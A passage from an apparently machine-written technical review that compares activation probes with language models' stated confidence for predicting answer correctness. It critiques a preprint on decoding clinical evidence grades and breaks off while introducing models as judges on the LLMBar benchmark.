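The probe and the forecaster's stated probabilities rank answers equally well, so the probe's whole advantage could come from its training labels. The forecaster's activations may hold no more information about its errors than its stated probabilities do. With the same labels, a researcher could replace each stated 93% with 70% and each 75% with 44%, without access to the activations. When a probe and stated confidence differ only in calibration, the probe should be compared with recalibrated stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues compared the forecaster's probe only with its raw stated confidence.

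They did compare probes with recalibrated stated confidence in a test on mathematics. The test used the original Qwen3-8B and a version trained to state better-calibrated confidence. They trained the probes on 3,999 problems and tested them on 580 solutions to problems from two American mathematics competitions. They recalibrated stated confidence with *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never decreases, so a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value.

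For the original model, which did not state a confidence in this test, the probe beat every measure based on token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.894, against 0.752 for the best of them, and its ECE was 0.083, against 0.270. For the model trained to state its confidence, the probe again had a higher AUROC than token probabilities (0.929 against 0.865). But the recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143. The paper reports the stated confidence's advantage in ECE as 0.040, although these two values differ by only 0.018.

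*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for Qwen 3.5 9B on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The study used *Platt scaling*, which fits constants A and B to labelled examples and then converts a score s into a probability σ(A·s + B). After scaling, confidence measures based on the model's output generally had a lower ECE than probes, but a linear probe still had the best Brier score, which depends on ranking as well as calibration.

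Token probabilities are another alternative to probes, and they don't require activations from the middle layers. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares the two methods on computer code. For Qwen2.5-Coder, token probabilities had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.703 vs. 0.677). For DiffuCoder, the probe (0.842) was about equal to the best measure from the model's output (0.838), but that comparison covers only 19 programming problems.

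### When the probe also ranks better

On factual recall and logical reasoning, Kale found that the best probe raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 over stated confidence and nearly halved the calibration error. Recalibrating the stated confidence cannot remove the AUROC advantage, which comes from ranking answers better.

Xi and colleagues found the same thing in two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token before the answer, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA only. They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four collections, with ten answers per question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

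| Questions | Share of answers correct | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions and 0.826 against 0.705 on NQ-open.

These results also show that recalibration is weak when applied to a different dataset. Assuming nearly all of the error in stated confidence is overconfidence, average stated confidence fell only from about 91% on TriviaQA to about 80% on EntityQuestions, while accuracy fell from 73% to 27%. A correction fitted on TriviaQA would map 80% to a value far too high for EntityQuestions. The probe's output fell along with accuracy, although it too was trained only on TriviaQA.

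The last row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that stated 0% for every SimpleQA answer would have an ECE of 0.066, lower than the probe's. Qwen3-14B also gave no usable confidence for 28% of its NQ-open answers, and Xi and colleagues left those answers out when they scored its stated confidence.

In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on how a model responded to small changes in its final activations. On versions of MMLU, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about 55% relative to the best earlier method. That figure is not a comparison with stated confidence.

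A probe can lose its advantage over stated confidence within a single conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a model answered questions and a user then tried to talk it out of its answers. Before the user's attempt, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564 and the probe had 0.848. Afterwards, stated confidence rose to 0.729 and the probe fell to 0.649. The probe's value had risen on answers that stayed wrong, so it now indicated whether the model would keep its answer more than whether the answer was right. A probe that works on single questions may therefore be unreliable after a user has argued with the model.

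### Stated labels in *Structured but Silent*

The same comparison is possible when a model states a category, which is closer to grading evidence than stating a confidence is. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that people might send to an AI assistant. Each request has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. A response counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

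The researchers trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. They gave each model the definitions and four worked examples before asking it to state the labels. Llama 3.1 8B stated all three labels correctly for 68.0% of requests, while the probe of the same model got all three right for 94.0%. Only the probe was fully correct on 29.6% of requests, and only the model's stated labels were fully correct on 3.6%.

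This comparison doesn't by itself show that the model had the right labels and failed to express them. Choo and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the words of the requests, using the same 1,600 labels and no activations from the tested models. The best one counted short sequences of words and letters.

| Model | Stated, four examples | Best text-only classifier, 1,600 examples | Probe, 1,600 examples |
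|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7% | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% | 86.0% | 94.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4% | 86.0% | 92.5% |

The gap between what Llama states and what a probe decodes from its activations is 26 percentage points. A classifier trained on the labels with only the text as input reproduces 18 of those points, which leaves 8 for what the activations add. An 18-point gap can therefore arise without any hidden knowledge in the model. This does not prove that supervision causes 18 points of Llama's gap, because the text-only classifier and Llama arrive at their labels in different ways.

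Supervision probably matters because some labels follow the study's own conventions. For example, "find a hotel" counts as not changing anything in the world, even if the person obviously intends to book one. Four examples cannot illustrate all eight combinations of labels, while the probe had 200 examples of each. The gap was also largest for whether the request needs outside information (97.3% against 78.8%) and almost zero for whether it changes something (99.2% against 98.0%), which the prompt defined by the literal verb.

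The activations did contain information that the text-only classifiers missed. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the number the user wants. The Llama probe got all three labels right for 60.5% of these requests, compared with 35.9% to 38.6% for the text-only classifiers. The researchers do not report how accurate the models' own statements were on these requests, so it is unclear whether the gap between stated and decoded labels persists there. They acknowledge that the probes and the prompts had unequal access to information, and that other prompts or training might bring out the same labels.

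A fairer test would give the language model the same 1,600 examples, in the prompt or through training, and then compare its statements with the probe's outputs.

### Difficulty, wording and familiar facts

The main objection to correctness probes is that they may predict errors without detecting anything about the particular answer. A model makes more mistakes on hard questions, so a probe that detected only how hard a question is would achieve a good AUROC, even if it gave the same score to every answer to a given question.

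In the forecasting study, Sarfati and colleagues applied a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and it had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as their final probe. At that point the activations are identical for all ten answers to a question, so the probe cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones. It may be detecting whether the news articles contain the answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% when they did not. The probe is useful for deciding which questions need more research, but not for checking the model's answer.

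Xi and colleagues measured the effect directly by comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. Their probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the samples. Using the probe to pick the best of several answers worked about as well as taking the most common one.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests how much activations add to simple features of the question, in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Including the activations raised the AUROC by about 0.05. The paper also compares pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question. In the 185 pairs where the model settled on its answer earlier in the wrong attempt, the probe identified the right attempt 76% of the time. In the other 52 pairs, it did so only 52% of the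 time, so much of the probe's success may come from detecting how early the model settles on an answer.

A probe's accuracy may also come from the wording of the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.814 and a classifier based on text features reached 0.778, so most of the probe's advantage over chance was available from the text. Probes for evidence grades could also rely on wording, so they need word-based controls.

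A probe may also respond to familiarity. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, stripped questions down to their names and nouns and found that these alone accounted for much of the probes' success on factual questions. They also cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who argue that probes mostly detect whether a model is retrieving a stored fact. If a model retrieves a wrong but familiar association, its activations look like those for a correct answer, so the probe would miss the kind of confident error that matters most.

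### Predicting errors from another model's activations

If a probe detects something specific to a model, it should predict that model's errors better than a probe of a different model. Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave all three models the same questions and trained probes on the activations each model produced before answering. For example, one probe predicted Llama's errors from Llama's own activations, and another predicted them from Gemma's.

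On the full test sets, the outside probes did about as well as probes of the model itself for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three in mathematics. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues (2025), who found, according to Ashuach and colleagues, that a predictor trained on several models' past answers can match a probe of the model itself.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the outside probes succeeded because the models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions for factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but gave no advantage in mathematics.

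The advantage on factual questions is small. In a version of the test that added a larger Qwen model as an outside source, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA for the three original models, averaged over layers. The published percentages imply that the models' own probes reached an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, barely above chance. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because on questions where the two models differ, any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed favors the wrong prediction about the other model. The result supports the idea that each model has some information specific to it, but most of what the probes predicted on the full test sets could also be predicted from outside sources.

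This matters for commercial models whose activations are private. If an open model's activations predict another model's errors nearly as well, a company could screen answers without access to the model that wrote them. It would still need labelled answers from that model to train the probe.

### Transfer to new questions

A probe's training questions rarely match the ones people ask later. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters for Qwen3.5-9B. They trained all the classifiers on questions that require combining several facts, then tested them on similar questions and on three collections of simpler ones. Some classifiers received only the text of the question, the model's answer and, in one version of the test, a passage with relevant information. Their own method combines activations with token probabilities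 and two other internal signals. They also rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe.

| AUROC for predicting correct answers | Similar questions | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a passage** | | | | |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| Combined internal signals | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
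| **With a passage** | | | | |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
| Text classifier based on word counts | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Combined internal signals | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

On questions like those in training, the text classifiers beat the 2023 probe and came close to the combined method. The benefit of using activations became clear only on the new collections, where both internal methods did better than the text classifiers, in some cases by a wide margin. The fine-tuned classifier apparently learned patterns specific to its training data, such as which forms of answer tended to be correct there. The results on the new collections are the best evidence that probes do more than duplicate information in the wording of questions and answers, though a general sense of difficulty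 or familiarity could transfer just as well.

Sampling remained competitive when the model had no passage. On TriviaQA, a measure of agreement among ten extra answers had an AUROC of 0.921, higher than that of any internal method, but the model had to generate those ten answers for every question.

Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on each of three datasets and applied it unchanged to the other two. The Llama probes beat the baseline of always giving the same answer by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 points on the others, so they kept 81% of their advantage. The Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the baseline on average when applied to new datasets. Gemma's probes had scored higher than Qwen's on their own datasets, so a good score there did not predict which probes would transfer.

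A probe may rank answers well on a new subject but give the wrong probabilities. When Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to mathematics problems, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones, but its probabilities no longer matched the share of correct answers. Anyone who wants to use the probe's output as a probability would need to recalibrate it on labelled examples from the new subject, as they would for the model's stated confidence.

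## The strength of clinical evidence: stated grades against decoded grades

A probe that predicts whether a model's own answer is right may be detecting traces of how the model produced that answer. But the strength of medical evidence depends on research that other people did, so a model can estimate it only from the wording of the claim or from what it learned about the research during training.

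In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters represent the strength of clinical evidence internally and whether they state it. Probes gave the right grade for about 47% of claims, while the models' stated grades were right for about 22%. Always answering "low" would be right for 48.5%. The preprint concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express, but its own controls suggest that the probes mostly respond to wording.

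### Where the grades come from

The collection holds 45,134 short clinical claims, which a program gathered from six public sources without manual checking. Together, four of the sources supply grades for 20,611 of the claims.

| Source | Graded claims | Typical text | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer | 19,870 | One finding from a trial, about 22 words | Automated score for risk of bias, split into "moderate", "low" and "very low" |
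| Medical reversals | 395 | A paragraph of about 130 words on a practice that a later trial overturned | "High" by default |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | A statement that a public health programme works, about 15 words | The panel's finding: "high", "moderate" or "low" |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The name of a service and who would receive it, about 9 words | The panel's letter grade, converted to all four levels |

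Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials, supplies 96% of the graded claims, so the results depend mostly on how it grades trials. Marshall, Nye and colleagues (2020) describe in *Trialstreamer* how the database estimates the risk that flaws in a trial's methods biased its result. They started from trials that human reviewers had rated with a standard checklist, which covers matters such as random assignment and blinding. A trial counted as low-risk only if it passed every item. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict this rating from the words, word pairs and word triples in a trial's title and abstract. They intended the score for ordering search results, and it ranks trials fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. It does poorly as a yes-or-no test, because it identified only 46% of the low-risk trials, and only 44% of the trials it picked out were low-risk.

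Tayebi Arasteh turned these scores into grades by rank. The top quarter of trials became "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low", because a fixed cut-off would have put almost all of them in one grade. Each claim is a single sentence of results, for example that polished surfaces were rougher than glazed ones but not significantly so. Nothing in that sentence indicates whether the trial used blinding. A model also gets no indication that no trial can score above "moderate", that an average trial counts as "low", or that the grade refers to one trial, not to all the evidence on the subject. If a badly run trial reports that a common drug lowers blood pressure, its label is "very low" even if dozens of better trials agree. A medical expert who saw only the sentence would probably do badly too, but the study has no human graders for comparison.

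The reversals make up 77% of the claims with the grade "high". *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) searched 3,017 reports of randomised trials for established practices that had turned out no better than an older or simpler alternative. All 395 reversals have the grade "high" in the preprint's collection, but the published summaries often suggest that the earlier evidence was weaker. For example, the World Health Organization had judged the evidence on vitamin A supplements for newborns insufficient for a recommendation before a large trial found that they did not reduce newborn deaths in Ghana. Earlier trials of hip protectors for elderly people had given mixed results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also warn that doctors adopt many practices based on non-randomised data or biological plausibility.

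The wording of these claims is also a problem, because the summaries report the later trial's negative result and most end with a sentence that begins "This is a reversal of". When a model is asked to rate the strength of evidence in such a paragraph, the question could refer to the evidence for the old practice or the evidence against it. A probe can learn to recognise the paragraph's style rather than the strength of the evidence.

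Only 346 of the graded claims, fewer than 2%, come from expert panels that issue formal recommendations. For these claims, a model could in principle remember the panel's view from its training text. Even these labels are not entirely consistent. When the community panel finds the evidence insufficient, the claim is graded "low", but the same finding by the US Preventive Services Task Force is graded "very low". The task force gives a D to services it advises against, such as screening for genital herpes, and this also becomes "very low". The preprint calls these claims "settled false", which would mean the evidence about them is not weak.

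### How the probes and the prompts worked

Twelve of the 22 models are general-purpose, six are adapted to medicine and four are trained for step-by-step reasoning. Six of the general-purpose models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which allows a comparison by size within one family.

Each model read each claim on its own, and Tayebi Arasteh fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token, using 14,425 labelled claims. The test set holds 3,093 others. To measure ranking as well as accuracy, the preprint combines the probe's four probabilities into an expected grade:

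s(h) = Σ_k r_k × p_k(h)

Here p_k(h) is the probability of grade k, and r_k is its rank, from 1 for "very low" to 4 for "high". If the probabilities from "very low" to "high" are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected grade is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.2, slightly above "low".

To get the stated grades, each model rated every test claim once from an instruction alone and once with eight labelled examples. The comparison includes a model only if at least half of its replies contained a grade and no single grade made up more than 80% of them. Sixteen models met these conditions without examples, and fifteen did with examples.

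The probe and the prompt therefore use separate passes through the model. The probe's activations come from the pass in which the model processes the bare claim, before anyone asks for a grade. Even a perfect probe would not show that the signal was present in the activations when the model wrote "moderate".

### The 25-point gap and the constant answer

The table gives medians across the models in the comparison.

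| | Probe | Stated, no examples | Stated, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the label | 0.342 | −0.034 | 0.075 |

Averaged over models, the probe was more accurate than the stated grade by 25.4 percentage points without examples and 27.4 points with them. The probe alone was right on a median of 1,126 claims, and the stated grade alone on a median of 354. The preprint compares both accuracies with 25%, the result of random guessing among four grades. Always answering "low" is a better baseline, because half of the trials are "low" by construction.

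| Label | Claims in the test set | Accuracy from always giving this grade | Probe's advantage, no examples | Probe's advantage, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77 | 2.5% | +50.6 points | −19.7 points |
| Moderate | 761 | 24.6% | −14.0 points | +25.0 points |
| Low | 1,501 | 48.5% | +40.5 points | +32.6 points |
| Very low | 754 | 24.4% | +39.6 points | +33.4 points |

The median probe is slightly less accurate than always answering "low", which is correct 48.5% of the time. Only the probes of the two smallest Qwen3 models clearly beat that figure, with accuracies of 53.7% and 51.3%. Both models were excluded from the comparison without examples because their stated grades failed its conditions, so none of the sixteen models in that comparison had a probe that was clearly more accurate than always answering "low".

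The low accuracy of the stated grades is a poor measure of how well the models distinguish weak from strong evidence, because it depends heavily on which grades they prefer to use. A model that only writes "moderate" or "high" can't be right on more than 27.1% of the test claims, however well it orders them. The last two columns of the table suggest that many models favour these two grades. The stated grades did better than the probe on claims labelled "moderate" when the models saw no examples, and on claims labelled "high" when they saw eight. Tayebi Arasteh attributes this change to the models' tendency to default to particular labels. The examples may have contributed to it, since they included two claims for each of the four grades, while only 2.5% of the test claims are graded "high".

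The preprint calls the gap conservative because it excludes models that did not give usable grades. Whether it is conservative depends on how those models failed. A model that wrote "low" for every claim would have failed the 80% condition but had an accuracy of 48.5%, higher than the median probe's, while one that wrote "high" every time would have scored 2.5%.

### What the ranking measures add

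AUROC and rank correlation are better evidence, because a constant answer does no better than chance on either. The probes rank claims better than chance. Their AUROC, averaged over the four grades, had a median of 0.718 across all 22 models, with a range from 0.695 to 0.757. When the labels were shuffled before fitting, the median fell to 0.448. This is below the 0.5 expected by chance, so 0.5 is the fairer comparison.

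The average AUROC of 0.718 gives the 77 claims labelled "high" as much weight as the 1,501 labelled "low". Most of the "high" claims are long paragraphs about reversals, which are easy to tell apart from single sentences about trials. If a probe identified every "high" claim perfectly, the mean AUROC for the other three grades would be only 0.624. When Tayebi Arasteh fitted the probes within a single source, so that differences between sources could not help, the median AUROC was 0.599, which is above chance but well below 0.718.

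The near-zero rank correlation between the models' stated grades and the labels is the strongest part of the result. Unlike accuracy, rank correlation does not penalise a model for grading every claim one level too high, as long as the order is right. Eight examples helped only a little, with the best single model reaching a correlation of 0.177.

The comparison still favours the probe because its expected grade can take any value between 1 and 4, whereas a stated grade has only four possible values, and a model could give the same one to up to 80% of claims. Many ties keep a rank correlation low even when the remaining differences are meaningful. Averaging the four grades, weighted by their token probabilities, could have reduced this problem in the preprint, as it gives finer rankings for stated confidence.

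The probe also learned from 14,425 labelled claims, while the models were given either eight labelled examples or none. This difference matters more here than it would for most properties, because the Trialstreamer bands are a convention specific to this dataset. Someone who has seen thousands of labelled sentences can learn which kinds tend to fall into the bottom quarter, but nobody could deduce this from an instruction to rate the strength of evidence.

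### A word-count classifier does better than the probes

To find out what the probes were responding to, Tayebi Arasteh trained another classifier on the same claims without using a language model. It predicts the grade from counts of words and short character sequences, giving more weight to rarer ones. Its AUROC was 0.789, higher than any probe's.

The preprint then added the word-based score to the activations. If the activations held useful information beyond the words, the combined classifier should have beaten the word counts alone. Instead, its AUROC was 0.056 lower on average, and it did not beat the word counts for any of the 22 models.

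This fall suggests that the probes were overfitting. The combined classifier received the word-based score alongside thousands of activations. A well-fitted classifier would have relied on that score and given the useless activations small weights, but this one apparently fitted chance patterns in the training claims. A probe with stricter limits on its weights might score above 0.718 at ranking claims, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small amount of extra information in the activations.

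Word counts probably succeeded because of how the labels were produced. Trialstreamer's risk-of-bias score comes from a logistic regression on word counts, applied to the abstract from which the claim comes. For 96% of the claims, one word-count classifier was therefore predicting the output of another from a short extract of the same text. Such labels would favour word counts whatever the models' activations contained, although the preprint presents the result as a finding about language models.

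Further controls separate vocabulary from other features of the text. The probes had an AUROC 0.113 higher than a classifier that used only the claim's length, its density of hedging words such as "may", and how common its words are. After a statistical correction for these three features, the probe's score still had a rank correlation of 0.379 with the label. After a correction for the word-count classifier's score, the correlation dropped to 0.114. The preprint reports that this remaining correlation was not significant in any of the 22 models. But with 3,093 test claims, a correlation of 0.114 would normally be about six standard errors from zero, so it is safer to describe it as small than as absent.

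The most demanding control took pairs of claims with different grades and tested how often the probe and the word-count classifier each gave the higher score to the higher-graded claim. If two claims use nearly the same words, a word-count classifier can only guess, so a probe that still ordered them correctly would have to be using something other than vocabulary. The collection contained almost no such pairs, so the control could not test for this. On the pairs that were available, the probe's accuracy was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the word-count classifier's, including among the most similar third.

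Probe scores from different models agreed somewhat on which claims had stronger evidence, with a median rank correlation of 0.393 between pairs of models. The preprint presents this as a common ordering that different models recover, but probes trained on the same labels and the same words would also agree in much the same way.

### Smaller models had better probes

Larger models' activations tended to be less informative about the strength of evidence. Within the Qwen3 family, AUROC fell from 0.757 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 for the one with 14 billion, then rose slightly to 0.725 for the largest. The downward trend was statistically significant both in this family and across all 22 models. Probes of the reasoning models had an AUROC 0.022 lower on average than probes of the others. Training on medical text made no reliable difference.

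Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to the surface statistics of words, which a linear probe picks up easily, while larger models reorganise the information in ways that are harder for the probe to pick up. Tayebi Arasteh adds that the trend concerns only what a linear probe can extract, not what a model can compute.

Overfitting could produce the same trend. Larger models generally have longer activation vectors, so their probes have more weights to fit from the same 14,425 claims, and the preprint used the same limit on the weights for every model. In the Qwen3 family, the loss from adding activations to the word-based score was 0.020 for the smallest model and 0.072 for the one with 14 billion parameters, as overfitting would lead us to expect. Repeating the analysis with a limit tuned separately for each model would help decide between the two explanations. Until then,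 the trend is a poor reason to choose a small model for a safety tool or to conclude that larger models contain less information about evidence.

### New grading schemes and new topics

If the probes had learned something general about evidence strength, they should still work on claims from a source they had not seen. The researcher trained them on two of the three grading schemes (Trialstreamer's bands and each of the two panels' grades) and tested them on the third. The median AUROC was 0.520, no better than with shuffled labels. Removing the activation directions that best identified the source did not produce a stable improvement.

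Transfer to new medical topics was better on average but very uneven. The median was 0.580, with a range from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. According to the preprint, the highest values occur where a topic's claims come from a single source with a simple pattern of grades, so the probe only needs to recognise the source.

A probe could fail across schemes even if the models have a general representation of evidence strength, because the schemes grade different things. Trialstreamer's bands estimate how carefully a single trial was run, while the panels judge whether to recommend a service. A perfect detector of careful trials might be useless for predicting the panels' recommendations. The sources also differ greatly in size. When Trialstreamer is left out, the panels' 346 claims are almost all that remains for training, and when a panel is left out,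 nearly every training claim comes from Trialstreamer. Whatever the cause, a probe fitted on this collection will not grade claims from a new source.

### Separating grade from truth

The probes might also have been detecting truth instead of evidence strength. The two have an unusual relationship in this collection, because most claims labelled "high" are reversals and therefore false, while nearly all the weaker claims have no definite truth label. Grade and truth are still strongly associated, and the activation direction that best predicted the grade also separated true from false claims, with an AUROC of 0.842.

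To break the association, Tayebi Arasteh used Evidence Inference, one of the two sources without grades. It contains reported trial results, such as that vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo. Tayebi Arasteh paired each result with its opposite, in this case that vitamin A decreases serum iron, and labeled the reported result true and the opposite false. Both have the same style, so a classifier can't distinguish them by source. The researcher gave all significant findings of this kind the grade "low" and built a set with 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims at that grade, plus 117 of each at "high".

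The direction for truth was the difference between the average activations of true and false claims. The preprint measured the angle θ between this direction, w_t, and the direction for grade, w_g:

cos θ = (w_g · w_t) / (|w_g| × |w_t|)

On the balanced set, the angle was 90°, and the direction for grade predicted truth at about chance level (AUROC 0.504). The preprint concludes that the model represents grade and truth as distinct properties.

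The angle adds little support for this conclusion, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In the preprint's original collection, the angle was already 89.3°, even though the direction for grade predicted truth well.

The AUROC of 0.504 is more informative, but the grade on the balanced set nearly coincides with the source. Almost all the "low" claims are sentences about single trials from Evidence Inference, and the "high" claims come from the panels and the reversals. A probe separated the two grades with an AUROC of 0.999, presumably because it only had to recognise the source. The experiment therefore shows that a direction that distinguishes these sources does not also detect truth, but it can't show that evidence strength has its own direction. The preprint acknowledges part of this limitation. It excludes the comparison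 of true and false claims within the grade "high", where truth coincides with source, and limits any positive link between truth and grade to weakly supported claims. On 34 such claims, a truth probe had a median AUROC of 0.585.

### Steering

The preprint also tested whether the direction for grade influences what a model writes. In six models, the researcher steered forwards and backwards along this direction at the last token of the claim, with strengths up to the average length of the activation vectors at that layer. The researcher then measured the model's stated certainty from the probabilities of words that express certainty, and repeated the procedure with three random directions for comparison.

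If the grade direction had a specific effect, stated certainty should have changed more steadily with steering strength along that direction than along random directions. This happened in three of the six models, and the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.393). Tayebi Arasteh draws no causal conclusion from this.

The null result may have occurred because the direction mainly reflects vocabulary and source, in which case there is no obvious reason to expect it to affect certainty. The experiment also measured certainty rather than the stated grade, and a model can give a low grade with complete certainty. The experiment did not test whether the direction would change a grade from "moderate" to "low".

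### A flag for weak evidence

The preprint proposes a simpler probe that labels each claim as weak ("low" or "very low") or stronger, without requiring the models to state anything. A hospital could then send the weak claims to a human checker. The probe's median AUROC was 0.692 (range 0.646 to 0.739), and its median accuracy was 70.6%.

In the test set, 2,255 of the 3,093 claims are weak, so flagging every claim as weak would be 72.9% accurate, which is better than the median flag. Giving every claim a 72.9% probability of being weak would have a Brier score of 0.729 × 0.271 = 0.198, which is also better than the flags' scores of between 0.2 and 0.3.

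The AUROC still shows that the flag can rank claims, and a hospital could use the ranking without the probabilities. The preprint reports that the share of truly weak claims among those flagged stays above 72.9% when the hospital can check only some of them. But weak claims are so common that checking the top 20% of the list would find at most 27% of them, even if the ranking were perfect. The preprint also reports that an ordinary text classifier does about as well. The classifier would be simpler to run because it needs no access to activations. Given the results on transfer, neither would be safe to use on documents from other sources without a new test.

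### The preprint's interpretation

Tayebi Arasteh argues that the finding that matters for safety is the gap between what a probe can recover and what a model states. A doctor who reads these models' grades learns nothing about how strong the evidence is, although a classifier that takes little compute could have provided some information. On this view, the gap matters whether the signal is deep or only vocabulary, as long as a probe can recover it and the stated grade doesn't reflect it.

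The preprint acknowledges much of what weakens this argument. It describes the signal as largely lexical and concludes that the models have not acquired a portable representation of evidence strength. It warns that probe studies without word-based controls and tests on new data overstate what a model encodes. It also notes that combining several grading systems into one scale involved judgement, and that other prompts or light retraining might bring out better grades, so the gap does not prove that the models are unable to express them.

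Some of the paper's wording goes further than these controls support. The word-count classifier recovered the missing signal from the claim's text alone, and did so more accurately than a classifier using the model's activations. Yet according to the discussion, only the representation can recover this signal, and methods based on the model's output cannot. There is little reason to conclude from these results that the model holds an answer it does not state. The claim's wording correlates with the label, and any classifier with enough labelled examples can learn that correlation.

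The poor result for the stated grades does not depend on the probes. When these models had to grade a bare claim with one of four words, their answers were almost unrelated to the labels. This is a good reason not to rely on such grades, but it is weaker evidence that the models misjudge evidence in general, because most of the labels depend on trial details that the claim leaves out. Medical products can avoid grading bare claims. For example, OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, grades evidence by scoring the papers it retrieves on quality, certainty and relevance, according to Fierce Healthcare.

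A more informative experiment would use pairs of claims that have nearly the same wording but that human experts graded differently after assessing all the relevant studies. The preprint recommends collections that separate grade from wording. If a probe ordered such pairs correctly, that would be evidence of a signal beyond vocabulary. Asking the same model to grade both claims would show whether it can state the difference.

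## Models as judges of competing answers: verdicts against internal signals

Developers use language models as judges to rank other models, pick the best of several draft answers and label training data. To test these judges, researchers have built a test set in which the better answer is deliberately made to look like the worse one. Clinical evidence still lacks such a set. A judge that relies on appearance should fail on it. However, a probe trained on part of the set can learn to pick the answer that looks worse, so a high probe score does not by itself show that the activations contain information about quality.

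### Comparing two answers and scoring one

In *pairwise* judging, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the model picks the better answer. In *single-answer* judging, the model sees one answer and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. The prompt may include a rubric that describes what each score requires. Grading a clinical claim as "low" or "moderate" is also single-answer judging.

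Pairwise verdicts often depend on which answer comes first. A cheap remedy for this *position bias* is to run the judge twice, once with each order, and average the probabilities it gives to an answer X:

P(X) = ½ × [P(X when X is first) + P(X when X is second)]

If a judge gives X a probability of 0.80 when it is shown first and 0.35 when it is shown second, the average is 0.575 and X wins narrowly. Averaging needs no labels, but it assumes that the position bias is consistent, as Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. It also does not correct *length bias*, a preference for longer answers, because an answer is equally long in either position.

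Single-answer judging avoids position bias, but its scores are unstable and often tied. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score the answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The steadiest judges gave their most common score for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady 40% to 50%. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score than the other in 50.1% of pairs and gave both the same score in 42.5%. On a ten-point scale, 27.1% of pairs were still tied.

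Answers of similar quality are harder to judge in both formats. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured about 200% more inconsistency on such answers, and found that human raters are also inconsistent on complex tasks.

### Below chance on LLMBar

LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the user's instruction. In its adversarial part, the other answer looks better on the surface and is usually longer. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open judges on this part, within a larger study of 64 models from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters.

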